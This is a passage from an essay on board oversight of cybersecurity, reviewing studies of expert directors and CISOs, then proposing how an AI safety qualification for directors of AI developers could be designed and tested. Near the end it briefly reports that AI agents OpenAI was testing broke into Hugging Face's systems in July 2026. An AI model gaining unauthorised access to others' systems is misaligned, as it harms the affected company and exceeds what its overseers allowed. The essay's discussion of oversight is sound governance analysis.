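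Li and colleagues found that a chief executive's IT experience and a board's technology ties reinforced each other. They had reasoned that size could either help by providing resources or hinder through bureaucracy, and their results favour the former. But a director who also sits on a technology company's board may know nothing about security, so such a tie is at best a sign that the board can get good advice.

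### When breaches bring in the experts

Frank expected boards with specialised committees and directors to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite for most of them. Frank attributes this to reverse causality, since companies often strengthen their boards after something has gone wrong. The same problem can make companies with newly hired CISOs look unusually prone to breaches.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that companies tended to add directors with IT degrees in the one, two and three years after an attack. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that breaches at other companies in an industry also made a company more likely to bring a CISO into its top management. Leaving out companies with breaches of their own would therefore not remove the effect of breaches on hiring, because the rest may have hired experts in response to a threat to the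 whole industry.

Frank tried to avoid this problem with fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself at different times. For example, a retailer might have breaches in three of the six years before it sets up a security committee and in two of the six years after, while a small manufacturer has no committee and no breaches in all twelve years. A researcher who pooled the two companies would find breaches in 33% of the years with a committee (two in six) and 17% of the years without one (three in 18), so the committee would seem to double the risk. Comparing the retailer only with itself would show that its breach rate fell from 50% to 33% after it set up the committee.

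Companies with security committees were significantly less likely to have a breach when the analysis included fixed effects. This is the dissertation's most encouraging result, but the committees may not have included experts.

The method can also overstate the committee's benefit. A company with a constant 1.5% risk of a breach each year might suffer its first breach in its fifth year and then set up a committee that does nothing. Its breach rate before the committee was one in five years, or 20% a year, and its expected rate afterwards is 1.5%. A researcher who compares the two periods would credit the committee with preventing more than nine in ten breaches, although the company's risk never changed. Some of Frank's result could have arisen this way.

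*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* also reports fewer attacks after companies added IT directors. It adjusts for how many attacks each company had already suffered, which reduces the risk of mistaking the end of a run of bad luck for an improvement. But a company that recruits a director after a breach probably also replaces old systems and hires more staff, and the analysis may attribute the combined effect to the director.

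### A substitute for an experiment

The most reliable way to measure the effect of expert directors would be to assign them to boards at random, but no company would allow that. The working paper instead looks for an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to appoint an expert but has no other connection with the company's breaches.

In a simple hypothetical case, IT experts are plentiful in one region, where 12% of boards have one, and scarce in another, where 2% do. The regions are otherwise alike. The yearly risk of a breach is 1.45% in the first region and 1.50% in the second. The estimated effect of an expert is the difference in risk divided by the difference in the share of boards with an expert:

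(1.45% − 1.50%) / (12% − 2%) = −0.5 percentage points.

So an expert would cut a company's risk from about 1.5% to 1%. Companies that hired an expert in response to a breach don't distort this estimate, because the researcher compares all companies in one region with all companies in the other, whether or not they hired an expert.

The working paper uses its instrument less directly, in what economists call a Heckman selection model:

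1. For each company and year, it counts the IT experts on the boards of companies based in the same state. The count is set to zero until the state has a law that makes companies disclose breaches.
2. It uses this number to help predict whether the company has an IT expert on its board.
3. It turns the prediction into a correction term, the inverse Mills ratio, which stands in for hidden reasons why some companies appoint experts and others don't.
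4. It adds this term to the main comparison between directors and attacks.

The correction addresses selection, the possibility that companies with IT directors were unusually safe or exposed to begin with. To address reverse causality, the paper relies mainly on timing, comparing attacks in one year with the board's membership up to three years earlier. It also notes that reverse causality would normally make expert directors look worse, so it can't easily explain why they were associated with fewer attacks. The results were much the same with either method.

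The instrument is doubtful. A disclosure law affects which breaches become public, so it is linked to recorded breaches directly, not only through directors. IT experts also cluster in states with many technology companies, which may differ from other companies in how well they protect themselves and how often attackers target them. The count of experts in a state seems to include the company's own directors, so in a state with few experts, appointing one noticeably raises the count that is supposed to predict the appointment.

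### Too few directors to tell

The working paper's sample includes very few directors with IT degrees, which is a more basic problem than its instrument. They held only about 0.1% of the board seats. Boards averaged 8.5 members, so no more than about 190 of the 22,106 firm-years can have involved such a director.

The paper reports fewer phishing attacks (fake messages that trick staff), attacks through wrongly configured systems and cases of unauthorised access. At the sample's usual rates, 190 firm-years would produce about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 of these incidents respectively, or 1.7 in total. Even if the directors made no difference, there would be nearly a one in five chance of seeing none.

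The size of the estimates suggests that something like this happened. They imply that one IT expert on a board of eight cuts these attacks by roughly 70% to 95%, which would be a very surprising effect for someone who attends a few meetings a year. The paper reports the results as statistically significant, but the usual calculations can greatly understate the margin of error when a very small group has few or no attacks.

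The total number of attacks was no lower at companies with IT directors, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Within the paper's margin of error, one expert on a board of eight could cut attacks by about three-quarters or more than double them.

The paper also claims that breaches were less severe at companies with IT directors, with fewer stolen records and lower costs. But it sets both numbers to zero for companies without a breach, so a lower average can come from having fewer breaches and does not show that companies contained them better. The total cost of breaches was not significantly lower.

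### Slower notices to investors

Gao studied how quickly American public companies reported serious breaches to the SEC between 2008 and 2020. Companies that paid their IT executives more reported sooner, while those that paid their other executives more took longer. Gao reasons that IT executives are paid to fix problems promptly, and that other executives worry more about the share price.

Boards that knew more about security slowed the notice, contrary to what one might expect. Where boards had more of what Gao calls "cybersecurity intensity", well-paid IT executives did less to speed it up and other well-paid executives did more to delay it.

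Gao defines intensity to include both knowledge of security and direct experience of breaches, including directors' ties to companies that had already suffered one. A director who was on another company's board during a breach could therefore add to it without ever having worked in security. Such a director may have learned that early announcements often turn out to be wrong or, less welcome to investors, how much an announcement hurts the share price.

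Gao's data also end before the SEC began requiring companies to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it is serious enough to matter to investors. Boards can still influence how long that decision takes.

### What directors do with a security report

Lowry and colleagues interviewed 38 people to learn how expert directors behave differently from others, which breach statistics can't show. They spoke to 20 directors, 11 executives in charge of security and seven consultants who advise boards. The researchers counted five of the directors as experts because they described themselves that way and had been directly responsible for managing security. Many participants were found through earlier ones, so the sample does not represent boards in general.

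Boards with and without experts did much the same things. They received regular reports from the CISO, asked questions and paid consultants for reviews. The researchers concluded that without expertise, these activities were often symbolic and did little to test management. Earlier research had mostly described boards that used symbolic oversight to impress outsiders, but the directors in these interviews generally thought they were doing the job properly.

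Many of the experts said that other directors asked superficial questions, such as how the company was doing or whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some directors took their questions from lists published by bodies such as NACD. A good list can help a director start, but one consultant said that the skill is in asking the second, third, fourth and fifth questions. For example, a director might ask whether the company backs up its data, and the CISO might say yes. An expert would then ask when staff last restored a whole system from the backups, how long it took, and whether an intruder with an administrator's password could delete the backups.

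CISOs' answers can be as much of a problem as directors' questions. One expert director described "a dialogue of the deaf", a briefing in which the CISO talks like an engineer and the lawyers and MBAs on the board nod and thank him, but nobody has communicated anything.

One director with security expertise volunteered for extra work and asked for an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the expert replied that without a review they couldn't know what to worry about. The company's CISO told the researchers that the review would not have happened without the director, and called the intervention a "kick in the ass" that had done the security team good.

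The other director, who was not an expert, met the CIO and CISO every two months to go through security in depth, and found it "pretty overwhelming". The CIO described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. The meetings may have made the director more useful later, but until then they took up the executives' time without providing any oversight.

### CISOs who coach their own overseers

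Boards that don't understand security often ask the CISO to teach them, and nearly all the CISOs in the study said they had tried to educate their directors. The problem is that some also told the board what a good security programme looks like, how advanced the company's own programme should be, or which kind of audit to order. One gave directors a list of questions to ask their CISO.

Lowry and colleagues use the term circular governance for a CISO choosing the standard, the measurements and the questions that the board uses to judge the CISO's own work. The board is then very unlikely to find fault with that work. Even an honest CISO might steer the board away from a weakness that he or she has not noticed.

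Not all CISOs are honest with the board. One said a former boss had told them to show the board everything in the best possible light. The researchers asked 33 other CISOs what share of their peers filtered reports to make themselves or their superiors look better, and the median answer was 40%. That figure is very rough, because only about 2% of the people invited replied and they were guessing about others. Four of the five expert directors were concerned about filtering, compared with about a third of the non-experts. (The paper's counts and percentages for non-experts disagree slightly.) One non-expert compared CISOs to internal auditors, who have no wish to hide things.

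This may limit the effect of laws that make directors liable for security failures. The threat of a penalty can make a lazy director work harder, but a director who already believes that the board is doing well may just hold more meetings of the same kind.

### Can a short course close the gap?

Several expert participants doubted that brief training could give directors the expertise they need. One said that an audit committee might spend a tenth of its time trying to understand security, "which they never will". Some non-expert directors said that training from NACD or similar bodies had helped them, and one found a CISO's briefing on current threats "eye-opening, and scary".

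Nobody in the study tested what directors had learned, so both sides are giving opinions. A short course could well teach a director what ransomware does, or why a company should practise restoring its backups, which would make a CISO's report easier to follow. It is less likely to teach a director to notice what a report leaves out, because people mostly learn that by seeing things go wrong.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* nevertheless recommends training and certification programmes for directors. Its evidence doesn't support this, because the paper did not measure such training. Even if directors with computer science degrees did prevent attacks, NACD's course would not necessarily give a director the same benefit, since it takes about 16 hours and a degree takes years.

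A researcher could test a security course for directors fairly cheaply. Half of a group of directors would take the course now, and the other half would take it a year later. Before the second group started, every director would question an actor playing a CISO whose report hid several serious problems. Security experts who didn't know which directors had taken the course would then count the problems each director uncovered. This would measure the skill that boards need, and it would require far fewer people than a study of breaches.

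### Both sides have something to defend

The researchers classified what participants thought about the value of expertise. Not everyone gave a view on both questions.

| Question and group | Yes | No | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions?** | | | |
| Non-expert directors | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Expert directors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Executives and consultants | 12 | 0 | 1 |
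| **Does effective oversight require expertise?** | | | |
| Non-expert directors | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Expert directors | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Executives and consultants | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Eight of 13 non-expert directors said that expertise did not substantially affect questioning, while all five experts said it did. Lowry and colleagues acknowledge that both groups may have been defending themselves. Expert directors have good reason to think that boards need people like them, and directors without expertise are unlikely to say they can't do the job.

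The executives and consultants mostly agreed with the experts. Consultants may want clients who take security more seriously and spend more on it. CISOs have mixed interests, since an expert on the board may support their budget but will also be harder to satisfy. One CISO complained that expert directors could get too involved and take up the security team's time. Another joined an interview at the invitation of a non-expert director. When the director doubted that an expert would improve oversight, the CISO disagreed, though this was unlikely to win the director's favour.

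One non-expert who sat on a board with a security expert said the expert's questions were no different from anyone else's. That may be true, or the non-expert may not have known enough about security to tell a searching question from a routine one.

Directors as a group seem less confident than the non-experts in these interviews. The researchers cite a survey in which 577 directors of American public companies rated their boards less effective at cybersecurity than at any of 18 other responsibilities. They also review studies that link directors' financial expertise with more reliable financial reports. These studies make it plausible that security expertise helps too. However, a security expert may lack colleagues who can follow the discussion, whereas a financial expert has them because every audit committee member of a public company has to understand accounts.

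The interviews give good reason to think that directors with security expertise question CISOs more effectively. But the interviews did not measure breaches, and nobody has yet shown that companies are safer when their boards ask better questions. A company can still ignore the problems that those questions reveal.

### How many boards have an expert

Lowry and colleagues examined proxy statements from 2019 for 1,000 American companies chosen at random from the Russell 3000. All the companies disclosed a financial expert, but only 14.7% disclosed a director with skills or experience in cybersecurity or a related field. A separate analysis, reported in 2023, found a director with cybersecurity expertise on 12% of S&P 500 boards. Both counts are old, and demand for such directors may have grown since.

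Boards with a cybersecurity committee don't necessarily put specialists on it. Of 239 directors on such committees at 62 companies, 16 had practical experience in security, five had completed training or a certification, and one had a formal education in it. At most about a quarter of the committees, then, had a member with practical experience. Researchers can't yet say whether certification makes a difference on boards, because five directors with training or a certification are too few for a useful comparison.

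### The case for generalists

Directors without security expertise have a serious argument for keeping boards as they are. A board has to weigh security against every other use of the company's money, and a specialist may not be the best person to do that. One director told interviewers, "We're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business." If a CISO wants $10 million to replace an old system and the head of manufacturing wants the same sum to make a factory safer, knowing a lot about networks helps a director assess only the first request.

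Another director pointed out that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be one today. A former CISO may also have little to offer on subjects other than security.

Other researchers, who interviewed more than 75 directors and executives who deal with boards, advise companies against trying to add more security experts to their boards. They think boards should concentrate on choosing a good CISO and overseeing that person well, much as they already do with other executives. Directors can watch how the CISO handles a real or simulated incident, judge whether briefings are clear, and hire consultants when they need technical advice. The researchers also warn that training quickly goes out of date. One director they interviewed, the technology specialist on several boards, admitted to having trouble keeping up.

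This advice depends on directors being able to tell a good CISO from a bad one, and the interviews by Lowry and colleagues cast doubt on that. A consultant told them about talented CISOs who used their charm to put boards at ease when things were going badly, and such a CISO would also give very clear briefings. Hiring consultants helps, but expert directors warned that a board without expertise may not know what kind of review it needs or whether the review was done well. A simulated attack is probably the best of these suggestions if an outsider writes the scenario, because then the CISO can't choose which weaknesses the board sees.

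Security experts' knowledge of particular attacks goes out of date within a few years, but their habit of asking for proof lasts much longer. A CISO who retired in 2020 would still know to ask when the company last tested its backups. Generalists' knowledge of security also goes out of date, and they usually have less of it to begin with.

*The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the same researchers as the interview study, suggests that companies with greater exposure to cyber risk may want to appoint a director with real cybersecurity expertise and experience. The study did not compare the benefits of such a director with those of a director with other skills, so it doesn't show how many companies should appoint one.

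A company with less exposure could get much of the benefit without giving up a board seat by paying an independent expert to attend the board meetings where the CISO reports and ask follow-up questions.

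## Which features should an AI safety qualification copy or avoid?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI systems that can do long tasks with little supervision. Their directors must judge whether management is preventing those systems from causing serious harm, including harm that nobody at the company intended. A qualification for these directors would have much in common with cybersecurity certifications, and providers already sell some related products.

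ISACA, which runs the CISM, now offers an AI risk certification called AAIR. According to SecurityBrief UK, it covers fitting AI into risk governance, managing risks over an AI system's life and running an AI risk programme. These are mostly managers' tasks. In July 2026 The Corporate Governance Institute (2026) launched a Diploma in AI Governance for company leaders in general, and described it as "globally recognised" when it announced the launch.

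### Is the subject ready?

The National Research Council advised against professionalising a security occupation until its body of knowledge was stable and there was evidence of a deficiency that a new requirement could fix.

Technical knowledge about AI fails the first test. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers certifying people who do AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. Technical standards for this work are still developing, and it is unclear what combination of skills the work requires. The government concluded that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature".

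A director's own work changes more slowly. Directors will still need to ask who ran a safety test, who paid for it, what it left out and what result would have stopped the release. An exam that mostly covered such questions could nearly meet the first condition.

There is little evidence that directors lack the knowledge a qualification would teach. Paul Christiano researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He may be right, but the cause could be competition between companies more than directors' lack of understanding. In a survey reported by SecurityBrief UK, only 38% of organisations identified the board or an executive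 as the ultimate owner of AI risk, and an exam can't fix that failure to assign responsibility.

The best evidence is indirect. Lowry and colleagues found that directors without security expertise often failed to test what managers told them, and AI is at least as hard to understand as security. But nobody seems to have tested the directors of AI developers. Before anyone writes an exam, a researcher could give these directors the same staged briefing that would test a security course, with the actor playing a head of safety. If most directors found the hidden problems, a qualification would add little. If they didn't, the syllabus could start from the problems they missed.

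Until someone does this, the case is strong enough for a voluntary pilot and too weak for a requirement.

### Deciding what to examine

Most security exams are based on a job task analysis, a survey of practitioners. The survey keeps an exam relevant, but there is little evidence that it makes the results better at predicting performance.

Surveying directors would also work less well for AI developers, because they have so few. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. If each had ten directors, the examiners would have sixty people to survey. If those sixty oversee AI the way most non-experts oversee security, an exam based on their answers would test symbolic oversight.

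The method is worth adapting. Examiners should also ask people who deal with boards but don't sit on them, such as heads of safety, outside testers and former employees who raised concerns. They should start with particular decisions, for example by asking what directors needed to find out before letting a model go on sale, and what they actually asked.

An AI safety qualification shouldn't copy the syllabus of a related job. A study by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute found that the skills needed vary even within AI auditing. People who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while people who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge.

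### Who teaches, who examines and who checks

A provider that sells a course and also examines its students has a reason to pass them. Certification bodies are supposed to keep teaching and examining separate, and an AI safety qualification should do the same. This argument rests on incentives, since no study appears to compare how people who qualified under the two arrangements later performed.

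The British roadmap's terms may cause confusion. The roadmap describes professional certification as a chance for people to develop their knowledge, and professional registration as an assessment of skills they already have. Most certifying bodies use "certification" to mean something closer to the roadmap's registration. Anyone who builds a scheme on the roadmap should state plainly which of the two a director has earned.

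An AI safety exam for directors would be hard to fund from fees alone. If sixty directors each paid about $4,000, roughly NACD's price for its course on cyber risk, the examiner would receive a one-time total of $240,000 and would have to pay for realistic cases and trained observers out of it. The examiner would be tempted to sell the exam to anyone who hopes to join a board, and then to make sure that most of them pass. A grant from a foundation, or a levy that every developer pays regardless of its directors' results, would reduce that temptation.

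Outside accreditation is worth copying too, though only as a check on procedure. According to the UK government, no body accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issues any of the existing AI assurance certifications, and their quality is hard to judge.

Buyers could easily confuse accreditation for certifying companies with accreditation for certifying individuals. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation would not cover an exam for individuals, for which the relevant standard is still ISO/IEC 17024.

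### Experience, conduct and renewal

ISC2 verifies candidates' years of work in security but not the quality of that work. The interviews with directors suggest that real experience matters a great deal for oversight, but only five of those directors were experts, so the evidence is modest.

An AI qualification should therefore base its experience requirement on decisions instead of years. A candidate could describe a case, from any industry, in which they delayed, changed or stopped something important for safety reasons. Two people who were there would confirm the account, including one who disagreed at the time. Requiring a minimum number of years in AI safety would be a poor substitute because the field is small, and many people with that much experience have worked for the companies they would oversee or still own shares in them.

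Companies can also appoint experts without an exam. Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because of his research, and a certificate would have added nothing to what people already knew about him. Because there are so few seats, appointing a few proven experts may well be quicker than building a qualification. The qualification makes more sense for the other directors on the same boards, who have to understand the expert's advice and decide whether to support it.

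Security certification bodies can withdraw a credential from someone who breaks their ethics code, which at least gives a dishonest holder something to lose. There is little evidence on how much difference this makes. The power is worth copying, with a code adapted for directors. The code could require directors to disclose financial interests in AI companies, and forbid them to mislead a regulator or to tell shareholders that they reviewed evidence they had not seen. A company might use a complaint to get rid of an awkward director, so the panel that hears complaints should have no members from AI developers and should publish how many complaints it receives and upholds.

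Renewing a security certification mostly means logging hours and paying fees, and nobody has shown that the hours improve holders' work. NACD's cyber-risk certificate never needs renewing, which would be worse in a field that changes as fast as AI safety. Examiners could instead give holders one new case a year, based on a recent incident with the names removed. Holders would write what they would have asked management and which answers would have worried them. This would take an afternoon rather than 40 hours of webinars, and examiners would learn something from what holders write.

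### The exam itself

Multiple-choice questions have the best evidence behind them of any part of security exams. In studies across many occupations, scores on job knowledge tests correlate at about 0.40 with performance, although as far as anyone knows, those studies did not include directors. A short multiple-choice test could check that a director knows what a safety evaluation is and what a company means when it says it has "contained" a system.

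Most of the marks should come from a live exercise, such as a simulated board meeting about whether to release a model. The director would get a briefing paper with gaps in it and 40 minutes with the executives who wrote it. This costs far more to run. It would not be feasible for ISC2, which has tens of thousands of candidates, but it is feasible for sixty.

A live exercise is also harder to pass with a chatbot's help. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may soon improve at such work, so the better reason to use a live exercise is that it resembles the job.

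Certificates of attendance are the easiest feature to reject, because regulators may accept them as proof of competence. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses how to check the oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. One option is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. A checklist would be simple to enforce, but the paper warns that it may do too little to reduce the risks.

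Boards face the same temptation. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Securing the Future*, an academic named Grimes says, "Two boards can both pass every compliance test and not be equally well-governed." The less well-governed board has only put together a file of documents, and the difference shows only when something happens that the regulators did not foresee.

### Laws that name a credential

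The Pentagon's directive 8570 guaranteed demand for security certifications without producing evidence that certified staff worked better. A law requiring directors to hold a specific AI safety credential would probably do the same, and would be harder to undo once providers depended on it. It could also exclude good candidates from an already small pool.

No such law seems close. The White House accord is a voluntary, single-page document with four layers of controls and audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to board oversight, but Mascellino mentions no requirement that the directors understand AI.

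The AI Act demands more, but of different people. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to August 2028 for another group of systems. This gives regulators some time to decide what to accept as proof of competence.

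In Britain, a consortium that the government convened in 2026 will write a voluntary ethics code and a skills framework for AI assurance before turning to certification, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, a professional body for people in computing, leads the consortium and had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals. Its chief executive wants them eventually to hold "world-class registrations and certifications". BCS could gain members and fees from this, so it should not decide whether the scheme works. Starting with ethics and skills is still the right order, and UKAS's membership of the consortium should make accreditation easier later.

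There is a fair argument for making a qualification compulsory, because the boards that most need help are the least likely to volunteer, and a voluntary qualification may end up going to directors who were already careful. A regulator could address this without specifying a credential by requiring each developer's board to complete an independent exercise every year and show the regulator the results. This would test the board as a group, which is how it makes decisions.

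| Feature | Lesson from security | Strength of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job task analysis | Keeps the exam close to the job as current holders see it | Fair for relevance, weak for prediction | Adapt: also ask people who report to boards |
| Outside accreditation | Checks how the examiner runs the exam | Good for procedure, none for performance | Copy |
| Separating teaching from examining | Removes a reason to pass one's own students | Sound reasoning, no comparison of results | Copy |
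| Verified experience | Years in a job don't show how well someone did it | Modest, from a few interviews | Adapt: verify decisions |
| Ethics code with withdrawal | Gives dishonest holders something to lose | Weak | Adapt: write the code for directors |
| Renewal | Credits record hours, not learning | Weak | Adapt: one new case a year |
| Multiple-choice exam | Job knowledge tests predict performance in many occupations | Fairly strong, but not for directors | Adapt: a small part of the marks |
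| Attendance certificate | Shows only that someone was there | Strong, since it tests nothing | Avoid |
| Law that names a credential | Creates demand whether or not holders do better | Strong on demand, none on performance | Avoid |

### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Some people think that almost all of the experience gained in cybersecurity applies to AI safety. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former Intel employee who now leads an AI safety commission, lists shared concerns, including access rights, suppliers and incident response. An AI agent with excessive permissions, for example, is a familiar problem for a security manager. But the piece also says that autonomous systems add complications, because a company has to ask whether a system could cause unacceptable outcomes by working as designed.

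The comparison is weaker for directors, because most security credentials are for people who operate or manage defences. The AI Act's rules on human oversight are also about operators, who must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop the system. A director of an AI developer would rarely do any of this. In *It’s tough being a director*, Joe Longo (2026), who chaired Australia's corporate regulator, writes that the law expects directors to take considered risks in the face of uncertainty and does not expect them to be soothsayers. An examiner should therefore mark how a director reached a decision, and give no credit for guessing correctly what AI will do next year.

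A director needs power as well as competence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists overseers' competencies, authority and responsibility separately, and a qualification can supply only competencies. Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Passing an exam probably would not have helped them. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors.

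This objection is serious, and research on security boards strengthens it. Lowry and colleagues note that earlier studies blamed symbolic oversight partly on powerful, uncooperative managers. CISOs have less power than directors, so a lack of expertise stood out more in the study's interviews. The founder of an AI company can be much more powerful than a CISO, so expertise may improve oversight less at AI developers than it does in security.

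It would still help if directors used the power they have, partly because outsiders see so little. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. The public has to trust METR without seeing that evidence, which Anthropic's directors can ask to see.

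Another difference is that the worst outcomes have no track record. Security researchers have over a thousand recorded breaches to study, and even those are too few for many purposes. Nobody has data on companies that lost control of an AI system with catastrophic results. A clean record proves little, either. Six companies over five years make 30 company-years. If each company had a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

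(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So 30 years without a catastrophe could not confidently rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per company per year.

Examiners can draw on smaller incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's safety and alignment work grew faster after it responded to the incident. Directors can learn a lot from such cases, but a board that could have prevented this one might still be unprepared for something worse.

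### Nine doublings in three years

ISC2 revises the CISSP outline about every three years. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In METR's original data this length doubled every four months. If that continued through a three-year revision cycle, it would double

36 / 4 = 9 times,

and 2⁹ = 512. A model that could do one-hour tasks when the examiners finished their outline would have a successor that could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 working weeks, by the time they replaced it. A topic that just missed one revision could wait about four years, as it can with the CISSP. That is 12 doublings, or a 4,096-fold increase.

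Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference over three years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a doubling time of 4.4 months would give about a 290-fold increase over three years, while 3.6 months would give a 1,024-fold increase. The task lengths are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

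METR's newest measurements support the general picture, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports continued exponential progress on some tasks and weaker results on tasks that require judgement and that a computer can't check.

OpenAI estimates from internal data that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

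The agents look much weaker when a higher success rate is required. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. His adjustment for ambiguous tasks involves some judgement, but the 512-fold figure applies to benchmark tasks and may greatly overstate the change in everyday research.

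Even if it were exactly right, a 512-fold growth in capability would not make a director's knowledge 512 times more out of date. Suppose that facts about current AI systems lose half their value each year, while knowledge of how to question evidence loses 5%. These rates are invented, but they show what matters. After three years, a syllabus with 80% of its weight on questioning evidence would keep

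0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.71

of its value. With the weights reversed, it would keep about 0.27. AI would have advanced equally far in both cases.

The lessons from the dispute over METR's chart are a good example of knowledge that lasts. Next year's numbers will be different, but a director who hears that a model can do 30-hour tasks should still ask how often it succeeds, on what kind of task, and who checked the results.

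Advances in AI can sometimes make the lasting part of the exam outdated too. If the usual safety tests stop working on stronger models, a director who learned to be reassured when a model passes them will be misled. Examiners could keep a stable core for three years, give every question about a current system an expiry date, and review the core early whenever testers report that an important method has failed.

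### Testing the qualification from the first cohort

So many security managers are now certified that it would be hard to test how well the CISSP predicts performance. An AI safety qualification could avoid this problem by starting as an experiment, in which the first cohort would take the exam but nobody would pass or fail.

The examiner should record scores before anyone in the cohort joins a board, and give them to an outside body to keep sealed. Otherwise companies might appoint only the high scorers, and the narrow spread of scores among directors (range restriction) would weaken the results. Sitting directors could also take part, but in a separate analysis, since they may have learned on the job what the exam tests. Candidates might object that they get nothing to put on a CV, but paying them for their time would be fairer than giving them an untested credential.

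Before the scores come in, the researchers should publish the measures of oversight they will use. Catastrophes are too rare, and directors' confidence in themselves is worth little. Better measures would include:

- how many of the problems hidden in a simulated report a director uncovers a year after the exam;
- how often the director follows up a vague answer with a request for evidence;
- whether, according to board minutes, that evidence arrived before the board made its decision.

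The simulation has to differ from the live part of the exam, or the study would only show that people who do well at an exercise do well when they repeat it. None of these measures depends on whether the director won the argument, which matters at companies where the founders can outvote everyone else.

Researchers already measure oversight in this way for people who supervise AI systems directly. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* suggests watching overseers at work for a set time and recording whether they notice faulty outputs and correctly override them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which overtrust in the AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. The researchers could count errors because they knew the right answers, as assessors would in a simulated board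 meeting.

The people who rate the meetings should not know a director's score, employer or reputation. They could work from transcripts with the names removed. More than one person should rate each transcript, because disagreement between raters hides real relationships. Suppose that the true correlation between exam scores and oversight is 0.40, and that two raters' marks correlate at 0.5 with each other. The correlation a study would find, and the number of directors it would need for an 80% chance of detecting it, depend on the number of raters:

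| Raters per transcript | Correlation the study would find | Directors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 59 |

With four raters, the study would need about as many people as there are seats on the boards of the six companies in the accord. A first cohort of 30 would be too small, because the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or higher. The researchers could add aspiring directors, or directors of companies that use AI heavily, and pool several cohorts. They should also check whether the exam predicts anything that a candidate's work history doesn't, since companies would otherwise have no need to pay for it.

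Finally, the outside body should commit to publishing the results by a fixed date, whatever they are. If ten providers each tested a worthless exam, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one found a significant benefit by luck. That provider would have good reason to advertise its result while the others kept quiet. A published null result would embarrass the examiner, but boards would then know to spend their directors' time on something else.
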